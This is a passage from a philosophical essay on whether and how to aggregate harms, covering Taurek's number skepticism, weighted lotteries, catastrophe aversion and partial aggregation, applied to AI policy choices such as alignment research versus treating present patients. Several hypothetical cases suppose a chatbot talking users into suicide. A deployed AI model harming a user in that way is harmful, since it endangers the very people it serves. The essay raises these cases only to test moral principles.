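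In a second argument, Taurek supposes that David owns the drug. David could then use it to save himself without wronging the other five. Taurek thinks any other owner may also give it to David, so no one has a duty to save the five unless the five have some special claim, such as a promise.

Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, answers that David is permitted to save *himself*, and that this permission does not extend to a bystander with nothing to lose. If it did, anyone permitted to keep his own arm rather than save a stranger's life would also be permitted to save one stranger's arm and let another stranger die. Taurek accepts this conclusion, but few others would.

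Parfit also thinks that a sum of losses is less mysterious than Taurek suggests. Someone who has fifty headaches in a year suffers more than someone who has one, although no single headache is any worse. If fifty people have one headache each, there is also about fifty times as much suffering as if one person had one, even though nobody feels all of it. Taurek could grant this and still deny that more suffering is morally worse, but Parfit could think of only one other person, C. S. Lewis, who seemed to hold that view. To the charge that saving the five shows unequal concern, Parfit replies: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." He sees some point in tossing a coin, since it gives David a chance, but thinks the extra lives outweigh it.

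### Breaking a tie without adding

The philosophers Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon tried to justify saving the greater number without adding up people's claims. Suppose a rescuer can reach either Alice or Beth. Their claims are equal, so he tosses a coin. Then he notices that Carol is next to Beth and that one trip would save both. If he still tosses the coin, Carol's presence makes no difference to what he does, and she can complain that he is treating her life as if it counted for nothing. Alice's and Beth's claims balance, so Carol's should break the tie. With larger groups, the rescuer pairs off people from opposite sides and saves the side with someone left over.

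Otsuka (2000), in *Scanlon and the claims of the many versus the one*, objects that Scanlon's argument still aggregates claims. Neither Beth's claim nor Carol's is stronger than Alice's. Carol's decides the case only because the rescuer has already counted Beth's against Alice's, so the two claims defeat Alice's together. Scanlon was not satisfied with his argument either. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, quotes his later remark that he had been "under no illusion that I had solved the problem of aggregation".

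Otsuka's objection seems right, but it matters mainly to people who want to avoid adding up claims altogether. The tie-breaking argument combines only equal claims, and someone could accept this while refusing to let many people's minor troubles outweigh a death. Bourguignon and Mossé (2025), in *How to count sore throats*, discuss Kamm's case of a choice between saving one person and saving another while also curing a third person's sore throat. They think the rescuer should toss a coin, because letting the sore throat decide would deprive someone of a fair 50 percent chance of living, which no number of sore throats can outweigh.

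Henning argues in *Numbers Without Aggregation* that the people at risk have a claim to a say in the rescue. If each has one vote and votes to be saved, the five outvote David. The rescuer therefore never has to add up the value of their lives, although David could reasonably ask why a majority should decide whether he dies.

Taurek's position also has trouble with consistency, as *Don't Count on Taurek* (2014) argues. On his view, the choice between saving Alice and saving Beth is a toss-up, and so is the choice between saving Alice and saving both Beth and Carol. But saving Beth and Carol is clearly better than saving Beth alone, since it is better for Carol and worse for nobody. If a toss-up means the two options are equally good, these judgments contradict each other. A follower of Taurek has to say that a toss-up means only that neither option is better, so improving one slightly need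 not settle the choice.

### Lotteries weighted by numbers

Some philosophers think David should have a chance, but less than 50 percent. Jens Timmermann proposed drawing one of the six names, saving that person, and then giving any remaining drug to the others. David then lives if his own name is drawn, and the other five all live if any of their names is drawn. Ben Saunders defended weighted lotteries of this kind in 2009.

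| Rule | David's chance against 5 | Expected survivors | David's chance against 1,000 | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save the greater number | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 3 | 50% | 500.5 |
| Draw one name | 16.7% | 4.3 | 0.1% | about 999 |

As the larger group grows, the weighted lottery comes closer to always saving the greater number. It still allows a small chance that a thousand people die so that one can live, and Parfit doubts that lotteries make such cases fairer. David is in his position through bad luck, and a lottery can only move that bad luck to other people.

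A weighted lottery is harder to run when one group faces only a risk, as in Arthur's choice between his ten patients and research that prevents 50 expected deaths among 100 million people. If each person gets one ticket, the patients have about one chance in ten million of winning. If each side gets one ticket per expected death, the patients hold ten of the 60 tickets and have one chance in six. Which lottery is fair depends on whether an expected death should count like an actual one.

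### One certain death or a small chance of a thousand

One person's certain death and a 1-in-1,000 chance that 1,000 people die together each amount to one expected death. Someone who is risk-neutral in lives thinks the two are equally bad.

Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, call a person catastrophe-averse if they prefer the less spread-out of two distributions with the same expected number of deaths. Such a person prefers one certain death to a 1-in-1,000 chance of 1,000 deaths, while a catastrophe-accepting person prefers the gamble. A simple way to represent both attitudes is to let the badness of d deaths be d^γ, where γ (gamma) is 1 for a risk-neutral person, above 1 for a catastrophe-averse one and below 1 for a catastrophe-accepting one. With γ = 1.2, the gamble is about four times as bad as the certain death. With γ = 0.84, which Rheinberger estimated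 from a survey about road accidents, it is about a third as bad.

It can be reasonable either to avoid or to prefer a risk that people will die together. The American president and vice president avoid flying together because losing both at once would do more damage than losing them separately. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and know that one of four planes is defective. They should all take the same plane, because that nearly removes the chance that some of them will have to mourn the others.

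The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom Rheinberger and Treich discuss, would prioritize preventing a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths over preventing 200 certain deaths. He thinks losing about two-thirds of the American population would be far more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people. He may well be right, since so large a loss could bring down the society that the survivors depend on. But this is a reason to count the further harm, which someone maximizing expected value can do without any special aversion to catastrophe. Whether extinction is worse than the deaths it involves is a separate question.

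Most of the surveys that Rheinberger and Treich review found catastrophe acceptance. In one British study, 67 percent of respondents thought that 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents on the London Underground were worse than the same number in a single accident, and 20 percent thought the reverse. Some studies found the opposite, including one about nuclear power. Most of the questions involved fewer than 1,000 deaths, so they are weak evidence about attitudes to extinction, and the majority's preference may not be right anyway.

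A further problem with AI is that nobody knows the probabilities. Stefánsson writes that experts who estimate the probability of human extinction from AI would readily admit that they are guessing. If a disaster that would kill 1,000 people has a probability somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, the expected toll is between 0.1 and 10 deaths. Someone following one cautious rule he describes would judge each option by the least favorable probability in the range, which here gives 10 expected deaths. She would therefore prioritize preventing the disaster over preventing one certain death, even if she is risk-neutral in lives.

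### Why an equal spread of risk favors catastrophes

Many people would rather spread a danger evenly than let it fall on one person. Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, proved that this preference conflicts with catastrophe aversion if people's risks are independent and the person choosing judges a policy only by how many people it may kill.

Suppose one policy will certainly kill the first of two neighbors and spare the second, while another gives each of them an independent 50 percent risk. The first always causes one death. The second causes no deaths with probability ¼, one with probability ½ and two with probability ¼. If D(n) is the badness of n deaths and D(0) = 0, someone who prefers the even spread must hold that

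½D(1) + ¼D(2) < D(1)

which simplifies to D(2) < 2D(1). Two deaths together must be less than twice as bad as one, and that is catastrophe acceptance. With independent risks, the chance that both neighbors die is the product of their separate risks, and for a given total this product is largest when the risks are equal.

Evidence on which side people take is mixed. Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), in *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, found that a majority preferred the certain death of one unidentified person to an equal, independent risk for everyone. In a later replication, 42 of 53 people chose the shared risks instead.

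Keeney's result applies less directly to AI catastrophes than it may seem to, because it can fail when risks are linked (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich 2017, *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*). Suppose two people face independent risks of death of 50 and 25 percent, so the chance that both die is 12.5 percent. Giving each of them a 37.5 percent risk raises that chance to about 14 percent if the risks stay independent. But the chance falls to zero if at most one of them can die, and rises to 37.5 percent if they can only die together. Extinction is an extreme case of people dying together.

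The assumption that only the number of deaths matters is also open to doubt. Exactly one neighbor dies whether a coin toss decides which one or the first neighbor is certain to die. If only the number matters, the two policies are equally good, but most people would find the coin toss fairer. Someone who values fair chances for their own sake can prefer an even spread of risk and still be averse to catastrophes. A regulator who accepts both of Keeney's assumptions and wants risk spread evenly, however, has to give a small chance of mass death less weight than its expected value.

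### Extinction risk if numbers do not count

Moreno (2022), in *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?*, examines whether the case for preventing extinction survives if different people's claims can never be added together. On this view, a donor should look for the strongest individual claim rather than the largest group. In her example, the donor can pay for mosquito nets or for AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend.

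So many people may live in the future that the person with the most to gain from help and the person with the worst life are both probably among them, which seems to favor the research on this view. But a claim gets weaker as help becomes less likely to work, and the research will probably make no difference to any given person, while the nets will almost certainly protect somebody from malaria.

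Large numbers could still matter if each future person's chance of benefiting were independent of the others', since someone would then almost certainly benefit. Moreno compares a drug that cuts the risk of death by 0.1 percentage points for each of 1,000 patients with a repair that makes a ship carrying 1,000 people 0.1 percentage points less likely to sink. The drug has a better than 60 percent chance of saving at least one person, while the repair has a 0.1 percent chance of saving anyone. She thinks reducing extinction risk is like repairing the ship, so she tentatively concludes that strict non-aggregation favors near- and medium-term problems.

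This conclusion depends on how well the research works, since Moreno accepts that her view would support efforts against extinction if they were likely enough to succeed. If a program could cut everyone's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe from 20 to 10 percent, each living person would have a strong claim to it. That claim would still rank below a patient's claim to be saved from certain death, but it could rank above a novelist's claim to lost royalties.

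### What a skeptic about numbers can say about AI

Someone who agrees with Taurek can tell Arthur that the 40 additional expected lives give him no duty to fund the research. But she can't argue that present AI harms come first because they are widespread, a point that campaigners against those harms often stress. If a regulator could stop only one of two chatbots, and one would drive fifty users to suicide and the other a single user, she would have to tell the regulator to toss a coin.

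Someone who agrees with Taurek can still support public spending against catastrophes. Taurek imagines a Coast Guard captain who can evacuate either the crowded north of a volcanic island or the nearly empty south. He accepts that the captain may have a duty to go north, but only because the islanders could all have agreed in advance to a policy of going where most people are. That policy gives each islander the best chance of rescue when no one knows where they will be during an eruption. Taxpayers could accept an AI safety program for a similar reason.

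The agreement breaks down once people know they will lose from it, as those who live permanently in the south do. Arthur's ten patients are in the same position because they already know they are ill. Moreno adds that people alive today could not make such an agreement with future generations, since they would know in advance that it puts them last.

Some institutions decline to save as many people as possible. Moreno cites a German triage law under which two patients who each need a ventilator for a week get no priority over one who needs it for two weeks. But few people would extend this to very large numbers. Moreno admits it is hard to deny that 10,000 fatal car accidents are worse than one, and tossing a coin to decide whether to save one person or the whole of humanity is even harder to defend.

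Most critics of aggregation do not need to deny that numbers matter when the harms are equal. Parfit points out that someone can choose to save one person from a great harm rather than many people from much smaller ones, and still choose to save a million people rather than one when the harms are equal. A critic who holds this view would prevent an AI catastrophe before a single present death if both were certain. To put Arthur's patients first, she has to argue from how unlikely the research is to save any particular person.

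## Many minor harms against a few severe ones

Someone who saves the greater number when every harm is a death still needs a rule for harms of different sizes. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon imagines that Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. Electrical equipment has mashed his hand and keeps giving him extremely painful shocks. Rescuers can free him only by turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes, which would interrupt a World Cup match with an hour left. His injury will not get worse if they wait. Scanlon thinks they should free Jones now, whether one million or a hundred million people are watching. Hart (2022), in *Tie-breaks and Two Types of Relevance*, agrees that fifteen minutes of football is too little to set against his agony.

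An AI company could face a similar choice. Suppose its chatbot is talking one user into suicide, and engineers can stop it in time only by taking the whole service offline, which will waste an hour for each of ten million other users. If all harms add up, the company should leave the service running if enough users would lose an hour. But if lesser harms never add up, we should save one person from death rather than a billion from paralysis, which is also hard to accept. To avoid both results, Scanlon proposes partial aggregation, in which lesser harms add up only if they are "relevant" to the greater one.

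### Aggregate Relevant Claims

Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, turned this idea into a rule that he calls Aggregate Relevant Claims. It has five parts:

1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help.
2. Claims compete if no single choice can satisfy them all.
3. A claim is stronger the more its holder would gain from help, and the worse off she would be without it.
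4. A claim is relevant if and only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim.
5. The right option is the one that satisfies the greatest sum of relevant claims, each weighted by its strength.

In an invented example, a claim to avoid death has strength 100, a claim to avoid losing a limb has 30, and a claim to avoid wasting an hour has 0.001. A claim is relevant only if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest competing claim, so the cut-off is 10 when a death is at stake. Claims to avoid losing a limb pass the cut-off, and four of them (120) outweigh one claim to avoid death. A million claims to avoid wasting an hour add up to 1,000, ten times the strength of the claim to avoid death, but none of them counts because each is far below the cut-off.

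The company should therefore take its chatbot offline, even though the ten million wasted hours add up to a total harm of 10,000. Without the relevance test, more than 100,000 wasted hours would justify letting the user die. Prioritarians would raise that threshold but could not eliminate it. The wasted hours still matter when no much worse harm is at stake, so a company that can prevent a wasted hour for either one million users or two million should choose the two million.

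Another way to protect Jones is to add up all the harms but cap how bad any number of minor harms can be in total. Steuwer, in *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals*, objects that if serious harms are capped too, there is almost no reason to save one more person from a severe disability once enough people are affected. The relevance test avoids this because every relevant claim keeps its full weight however many there are.

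### Whether most people agree

Much of the case for the rule depends on the judgment that no number of trivial harms can outweigh a death. In *Partial Aggregation* (2025), Kneer and Viehoff report three online experiments that tested how common such judgments are among Americans. In the first, 77 people (after exclusions) read about a hospital that could afford one new operating room. The hospital could use the room to treat either ten patients a quarter for appendicitis that would otherwise kill them or a larger number for something less serious. Participants could say how many patients would justify the second option, or answer that no number would.

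| Lesser condition | "No number" would outweigh the ten lives |
|---|---|
| Small cyst on the hand, mildly painful once a month | 94% |
| Chronic knee damage | 82% |
| Noncancerous growth that causes constant headaches | 68% |

The participants also compared the lesser conditions with one another. Over all six comparisons, 58 percent answered "no number" in some cases but not in others, as partial aggregation predicts. Only 3 percent were always willing to add up the milder harms. The other 39 percent never were, so they would put the worst-off patients first even where Voorhoeve would let enough less severely ill patients outweigh them.

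A larger survey found more varied views. Luptakova and Voorhoeve (2023), in *How Do People Balance Death against Lesser Burdens?*, asked 389 people in Britain to choose between curing a fatal illness and curing either a nail disease or paraplegia. Seventy-one percent thought that no number of nail cures could outweigh saving 100 lives, but only 13 percent thought the same of paraplegia cures. Only 33 percent gave a full set of answers that fits partial aggregation, while 12 percent always aggregated and 12 percent never did. The other 44 percent fitted none of these views, mostly because they gave equal priority to equal-sized groups whose illnesses they had rated as unequally severe.

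These studies are better evidence against full aggregation than for Voorhoeve's rule. Critics such as Parfit and Broome suspect that the underlying judgment is unreliable because nobody can picture a billion headaches. Mann (2026) defends the judgment against this charge in *The Relevance View*. The chatbot case may support her defense a little, since ten million users is an ordinary number for a technology company and the answer seems no less clear.

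### Where the cut-off comes from

The cut-off of a tenth is only stipulated. In *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (2015), Voorhoeve tries to derive the cut-off from how far people may favor themselves. Suppose someone can use his own resources either to avoid becoming paraplegic or to cure a stranger's fatal illness. Saving the stranger would be admirable, but he may save himself instead, though he may not let the stranger die just to spare himself a headache. Voorhoeve proposes that a claim is relevant exactly when its holder could permissibly put it ahead of the strongest competing claim in a one-to-one comparison.

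This test separates real conflicts from apparent ones. A viewer with the minimum concern for others that morality requires should put Jones's rescue ahead of her own enjoyment. This is true of every viewer, so nobody's permissible point of view favors waiting. When paraplegia competes with death, each person can reasonably press her own claim, and adding up the claims is a way to settle the conflict. Steuwer argues that a rescuer could tell someone left with a headache that she would not have been allowed to spare herself the headache if someone else would die as a result, so she cannot complain that a stranger with no special concern for her did not spare her either.

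Kamm and the philosopher Victor Tadros reject this derivation. They think that a person may keep her own finger rather than save a stranger's life, but that a third party should never let someone die to save other people's fingers, however many. If both judgments are right, a cut-off based on permissible self-concern is in the wrong place, because it would let lost fingers count against a death. Tadros treats relevance as morally basic, with no deeper explanation.

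Kneer and Viehoff's third experiment suggests that many people hold both judgments. They asked 138 people whether a hospital should ever treat severed fingers rather than save one patient with a head injury, and 66 percent said no number of fingers would justify it. Participants then chose the greatest harm they would be morally required to accept to rescue a man from a burning building. On Voorhoeve's account, those who thought fingers could never outweigh a life should also have felt obliged to give up a finger, but about 41 percent of them set their limit below the loss of a finger. Across the whole sample, the two answers were barely correlated (0.16, not statistically significant).

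As Kneer and Viehoff say, this does not refute Voorhoeve, because his argument is about what morality permits, not what people believe. He could also reply that a great many lost fingers do outweigh a death, which is far easier to accept than the same claim about headaches. But the result makes it harder for him to claim that his cut-off simply makes common sense explicit.

### Groups with mixed harms

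In the examples so far, everyone on a given side faces the same harm, but AI harms are seldom so uniform. An hour-long chatbot outage would waste most users' time, but it might cause a few to miss urgent medical advice. Tomlin (2017), in *On limited aggregation*, shows that Voorhoeve's fourth clause is ambiguous in such cases, because "the strongest competing claim" could mean the strongest claim on either side or only the strongest claim on the opposite side. He calls this the anchoring problem.

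Suppose a broken wrist has strength 5, which makes it relevant to a lost limb (cut-off 3) but not to a death (cut-off 10). A lifeboat crew can reach either group A, where 100 people will each break a wrist, or group B, where ten people will each lose a limb. The totals are 500 and 300, so the crew heads for A. Then they learn that A also includes someone who will die without help. If every claim must be relevant to the strongest claim on either side, the broken wrists no longer count. Group A is now worth 100 against B's 300, so the crew must go to B instead. Tomlin objects that adding a claim to a group should never make the group less worth saving.

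Comparing each claim only with the strongest one on the opposite side has an equally odd result. Suppose A contains one dying person (100) and B contains four people who will each lose a limb (120 in total), so the crew should save B. Now add five people with broken wrists to A and a billion to B. The five count because they are compared with people losing limbs, which raises A to 125. B stays at 120 because its billion broken wrists are compared with a death and so count for nothing. The crew must now save A, although B gained more claims of the same kind. This violates what Tomlin calls Equal Consideration for Equal Claims. He tries two other ways of choosing which claims to compare and fears that none can satisfy both principles.

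Tadros's answer is to make relevance local. An irrelevant claim cannot help to defeat the stronger one, but it can still count against weaker claims elsewhere in the same choice. Van Gils and Tomlin have since developed this into a procedure called Sequential Claims-Matching. In the lifeboat case it works like this:

1. Start with the strongest claim, the death in A. Only lost limbs are relevant to it, and three and a third of them match it. Set these claims aside.
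2. The strongest claims left are B's remaining limbs, worth 200. Broken wrists are relevant to lost limbs, and forty of them match the 200.
3. Sixty broken wrists are left in A and nothing is left in B, so the crew keeps going toward A.

In the second case the procedure favors B, as it should, because the billion broken wrists can now count against the five.

Local relevance has trouble with ties, however. Suppose two chatbots are each about to drive one user to suicide, the company can stop only one of them, and stopping the second would also save somebody an hour. The two deaths balance each other, so under local relevance the hour decides who lives. The same objection underlies Kamm's sore-throat case, and Kneer and Viehoff's second experiment found some support for it. They described two snakebite victims and one dose of antidote. When saving one victim would also cure her husband's half-hour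 headache, 55 percent of participants thought the rescuer should toss a coin. When it would spare him a lifetime of weekly headaches, only 22 percent did, and 67 percent would help the couple. *Fair Chances vs. Better Outcomes in Complex Moral Trade-Offs* (2026) repeats the test with 309 people and finds a similar drop in support for a coin toss, from 65 to 37 percent.

These answers suggest, as Hart argues, that there are two kinds of relevance. He thinks a sore throat should not decide which of two people lives but a hundred lost hands should, even if no number of lost hands could outweigh a death. Someone about to lose a hand may not be entitled to save it instead of another person's life, but could still be entitled to put it ahead of that person's 50 percent chance of being saved by a coin toss.

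Steuwer proposes a different hybrid, in which the rescuer matches claims locally but anyone with a strong claim can veto an irrelevant claim if counting it would prevent her rescue. A wasted hour may then count in favor of saving a dying person but can never be the reason she dies. Steuwer admits that under this rule, adding one equally severe claim to each side can change which side one should save. Both hybrids fit the judgments better than Voorhoeve's original rule, though a regulator applying them to thousands of complaints might reasonably want a simpler rule.

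### Cycles and packages

Comparisons between pairs of options can also form a cycle when there are three or more options. Suppose a rescuer can prevent one death, four lost limbs or thirty broken wrists, with total harms of 100, 120 and 150 respectively. The limbs outweigh the death, and the wrists outweigh the limbs. But the death outweighs the wrists, because a broken wrist is too minor to count against a death. Whichever option the rescuer picks, she should have picked another.

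Voorhoeve judges relevance against all the options at once. The possible death makes the broken wrists irrelevant, so the rescuer should save the limbs. If preventing the death were not an option, she should prevent the broken wrists instead. An option she doesn't take therefore changes which of the other two she should choose, and someone could get an AI regulator to work on the limbs by adding a fatal case to its agenda. Voorhoeve and Kamm reply that the extra option changes what respect requires. Letting a person die to prevent broken wrists would insult her in a way that letting her die to save several people's limbs would not.

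Privitera (2017) argues in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?* that Voorhoeve's attempt to deal with cycles fails. Part of the worry is that someone with cyclic preferences might pay a little to swap the death for the limbs, the limbs for the wrists and the wrists for the death again, and end up where she started with less money. Privitera adds that if people must do the right thing even when it involves some personal sacrifice, the rule will sometimes require them to make unnecessary sacrifices.

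Mann (2022), in *Relevance and Nonbinary Choices*, also rejects Voorhoeve's solution. On her account, the rescuer has a reason to save the wrists rather than the limbs, but no reason to save the wrists rather than the life. Each such reason compares only two options, and Mann uses these reasons to build a rule for choices among more. Cycles are less damaging to a view about whom to help than to one about which outcome is best. If outcome A is better than B and B is better than C, it seems that C cannot be better than A. But as Tomlin notes, even for a utilitarian, whom to help can depend on who else could be helped.

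The philosopher Joe Horton thinks such problems show that we should always aggregate. In the case he makes against partial aggregation, one group of views gives results like the switch caused by five broken wrists, where fewer and weaker additions turn the losing side into the winner. The other group lets two losing sides beat two winning sides when the choices are combined. For example, one death beats a hundred broken wrists, and four lost limbs beat one death. Put the winners into one package and the losers into another:

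| | Contents | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Winners | one death, four lost limbs | 220 |
| Losers | one death, a hundred broken wrists | 600 |

On a purely local view, the deaths in the two packages balance out, the wrist injuries can be weighed against the limb injuries, and the package combining the two sides that lost separately wins. A legislature that had to vote for one package or the other would therefore reverse both verdicts it would have reached by taking the choices one at a time.

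Hart replies in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* (2025) that defenders of limited aggregation can avoid the first result, which would be devastating, and can accept the second, which is unavoidable. That seems fair for the packages above, because someone dies whichever package wins the combined vote, so nobody is left to die merely to prevent broken wrists. Full aggregation avoids all of these puzzles, but only by accepting that Jones should wait if enough people are watching.

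### Which AI priorities change

Voorhoeve confines his argument to naturally occurring harms whose victims are certain to suffer without help. People cause AI harms, which may give the victims further claims against whoever is responsible. Leaving those claims aside, the rule gives the results below for a regulator who has staff for only one case and knows what will happen in any case she ignores. The strengths are again invented.

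| Harm to each person | Strength | Number needed to outweigh one death, if everything adds up | Cut-off at a fiftieth | Cut-off at a tenth | Cut-off at a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of a limb | 30 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A year of wrongful imprisonment | 20 | 6 | 6 | 6 | no number |
| Job loss followed by years out of work | 12 | 9 | 9 | 9 | no number |
| Job loss followed by a similar job | 3 | 34 | 34 | no number | no number |
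| A wasted hour | 0.001 | 100,001 | no number | no number | no number |

Partial aggregation makes the clearest difference in the last line. Minor privacy losses, slightly worse service, small overcharges and the few cents each person might claim for scraped data all belong near it. Suppose a pricing algorithm overcharges ten million customers by a dollar each. Stopping it would save them $10 million, which is worth more than preventing a death at $7 million per life, the lowest official figure that Shulman and Thornley cite. Economists derive that figure from small risks, and many would hesitate to use it for someone who is certain to die. A follower of Voorhoeve would prevent the death instead. She would also free one wrongly imprisoned person before stopping the overcharging, because losing a dollar is too minor to be relevant to either a death or a year in prison. But if the regulator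 could recover the $10 million and spend it on medical treatment, acting on the overcharging would save lives too.

Some privacy losses are severe. A leak of millions of people's viewing habits may do each of them little harm, while a leak of one woman's address to a violent former husband may lead to her death. The test applies to what each person stands to lose, so the number of records in a leak is a poor guide to its priority.

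Job loss is harder to place. Voorhoeve's test is whether someone may keep her job rather than save a stranger's life. She probably may not if she would soon find a similar job, but many people would think she may if she would otherwise lose her home and never work in her trade again. Clause 3 also makes a poor worker's claim stronger than a rich one's when their losses are equal. At a cut-off of a tenth, nine lasting job losses outweigh a death, but no number of brief ones does. Seven brief job losses are enough to outweigh a year's wrongful imprisonment, for which the cut-off is only 2. Whether mass unemployment caused by AI can outweigh a few deaths therefore depends on the cut-off chosen and on how long people stay out of work.

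Any sharp cut-off produces strange results near it. A million people with claims of 9.9 could not outweigh one death, but eleven people with claims of 10 could. Mann describes a proposal by the philosopher Alec Walen to let the weight of a claim shrink gradually to zero as the competing claim gets stronger. This would suit job loss better, because the effects of losing a job vary so much from person to person.

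Repeated small harms to one person add up before the relevance test applies, because the claim belongs to the person rather than to each incident. If wasted hours add up linearly, someone who loses an hour a day to badly designed automated services has a claim of strength 10 after 10,000 days (about 27 years), which is just enough to be relevant to a death. But regulators usually deal with one product at a time, and each one might waste only an hour or less of that person's time.

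Suppose a regulator chooses 10,000 times between preventing one death and sparing the same million people an hour. The rule tells her to prevent the death every time, which saves 10,000 people. If she faced one combined choice instead, each of the million would have a relevant claim of 10, and together their claims would outweigh the deaths by 10 million to 1 million. So the rule's verdict depends on whether she decides case by case or all at once. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, shows that such conflicts, which Horton first raised for risky choices, also arise when every outcome is certain. Wu rejects the principles that would require the same verdict for a series of choices as for the combined choice, partly because they conflict with the common view that people may give some priority to their own interests. That defends the rule's consistency, but it doesn't tell a regulator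 whether to decide case by case or all at once.

Another difficulty is that almost everything competes for public money. The salary of an official who investigates overcharging could pay for somebody's life-saving treatment. If a government applied the rule to its whole budget, it would leave minor harms unaddressed for as long as anyone was dying for lack of funds. Governments can use the rule within a narrower field. The Dutch health authority, for example, holds that a patient who loses less than a tenth of a healthy year annually to an illness has no claim on public money that could pay for life-saving treatment instead. An AI regulator could adopt a similar threshold for its own cases, but which harms it then neglected would depend on how the government had divided up its responsibilities.

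Deaths are always relevant to one another, so a critic who uses the relevance test against spending on catastrophic risk must show that the low probability of a death weakens a claim in the same way as the smallness of an injury does.

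## Claims to a very small chance of being saved

Arthur's grant for AI security research would cut each of 100 million citizens' risk of dying in an AI catastrophe from one in a million to one in two million. Judged ex ante, each citizen's chance of survival rises by 0.00005 of a percentage point, about one two-millionth of what each of his ten patients would gain from treatment. To rule out the research under partial aggregation, Curran has to show that a tiny risk of death is more like a headache than like a death.

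### Crossing the road

Curran's sacrifice test adapts Voorhoeve's account of relevance. A claim against harm x is relevant to a claim against harm y only if a person would be permitted to refuse to suffer x to spare someone else y. Curran applies the test to Harry, who sees a child choking on a sweet across the road and is the only person who can help. Visibility is poor, so there is a very small chance that an unseen vehicle will kill him if he crosses. Most people would say that he must cross anyway, so his claim to avoid a tiny risk of death fails the test. Curran concludes that 100 million such claims are as irrelevant to the patients' claims as headaches would be.

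The usual objections to aggregation also seem to her to apply. Nobody experiences the sum of 100 million small improvements in prospects, and weighing them against a dying patient's claim seems to take too little account of what the patient stands to lose. Some people have told her they might judge differently in a more abstract case, such as entering a low-risk death lottery to save the child. She trusts everyday cases more because she thinks a moral theory should be usable in practice.

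The road case fits a weaker conclusion equally well. Harry must cross even if his risk counts in full, because a small chance of one death is far less bad than a probable one. To separate the two explanations, we need a case in which many people run the risk for the same rescue. If 100 million people each had to take an independent one-in-two-million chance of death to save ten, about 50 of them would die, and it is hard to believe that morality requires this. A billion people could more reasonably be asked to bear a headache each to save one life. This suggests that tiny risks of death, unlike headaches, add up across people.

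### One shared risk or many separate ones

A defender of the research could instead judge ex post and count the deaths, whoever the victims turn out to be. Curran accepts that this would help if the citizens' risks were independent. About 100 citizens would then die without the grant and about 50 with it, so Arthur could tell the patients that treating them would mean about 50 more deaths among other people.

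But an AI catastrophe of the kind she describes kills either everyone in the country or nobody, so there is no outcome in which fifty people die.

| | Independent risks | One shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| Expected lives saved by the grant | 50 | 50 |
| Chance that the grant saves anyone | practically 100% | 0.00005% |
| Ex post claims to the grant | equivalent to about 50 claims against death | 100 million claims, each discounted by 99.99995% |

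If the risk is shared, Arthur can be almost certain that nobody will die as a result of his treating the patients. He can't justify abandoning them by pointing to people he expects to save, so Curran thinks the ex post view also requires him to treat them.

Curran's result depends on when the claims are discounted. In the 2022 working paper, she explains that someone who aggregates freely would add up the 100 million claims and then discount the total, which leaves the equivalent of fifty deaths. A critic of aggregation has to discount each claim separately. A partial aggregationist might still try to judge which claims are relevant before discounting them, so that a possible death counts as a death. Curran replies with the example of a new flight path that would save many travelers time but expose an island's only inhabitant to a tiny risk that a plane will fall on him. If his possible death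 counted as a death when relevance was judged, the shorter journeys would be irrelevant, however many there were, and nobody could justify the flights.

In the working paper, Curran openly rejects the principle of "Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss". The journal version no longer names it, but Curran still holds that an expected death toll matters only as a guide to what will probably happen. Giving up the principle is a large concession. A citizen's own chance of dying is the same in both columns of the table, so she might wonder why her claim on Arthur should depend on whether her neighbors would die with her.

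### Cash transfers, bed nets and AI research

Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views*, reaches a similar conclusion about a donor with $1 million to give. GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to extremely poor families in Uganda, would use the money to help about a thousand households. Giving it to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which does fundamental research on AI, would have a very small chance of greatly improving the lives of a vast number of future people. Heikkinen thinks the most plausible views that limit aggregation favor the cash transfers, unless the research has an overwhelmingly higher expected value.

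This argument uses the ex ante view, which Heikkinen supports with a case adapted from the philosopher Johann Frick. A million children will die unless they all receive one of two vaccines. The first fails in 1 percent of children at random, so 10,000 will die, but nobody knows in advance which. The second protects everybody except 10,000 known children with a certain gene, whom it will kill. Most people would choose the first. Someone who judges ex post sees 10,000 deaths either way and has no reason to prefer the first. However, some of the preference may arise because the second vaccine kills children, whereas the first fails to save them.

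The philosophers Greaves and MacAskill have objected that voting, or fighting in the Second World War, also gives any one other person only a tiny expected benefit, yet people may be obliged to do it. Heikkinen answers that small claims count in such cases, and are set aside only when meeting them would mean leaving somebody to die. This answer works better for voting than for war, since governments at war spend enormous sums that could have saved sick people.

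In Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF*, Bob Fischer and an anonymous co-author make a related case for the Against Malaria Foundation, which supplies bed nets. They start from contractualism, Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if it cannot be justified to each person it affects, and argue that a contractualist should treat large and small probabilities of death in the same way as large and small injuries. In their example, Amy has a 50 percent chance of dying within the hour and 200 other people have a 1 percent chance each. Removing the danger to the 200 would prevent two deaths in expectation, while removing the danger to Amy would prevent half a death, but they think Amy's claim probably wins.

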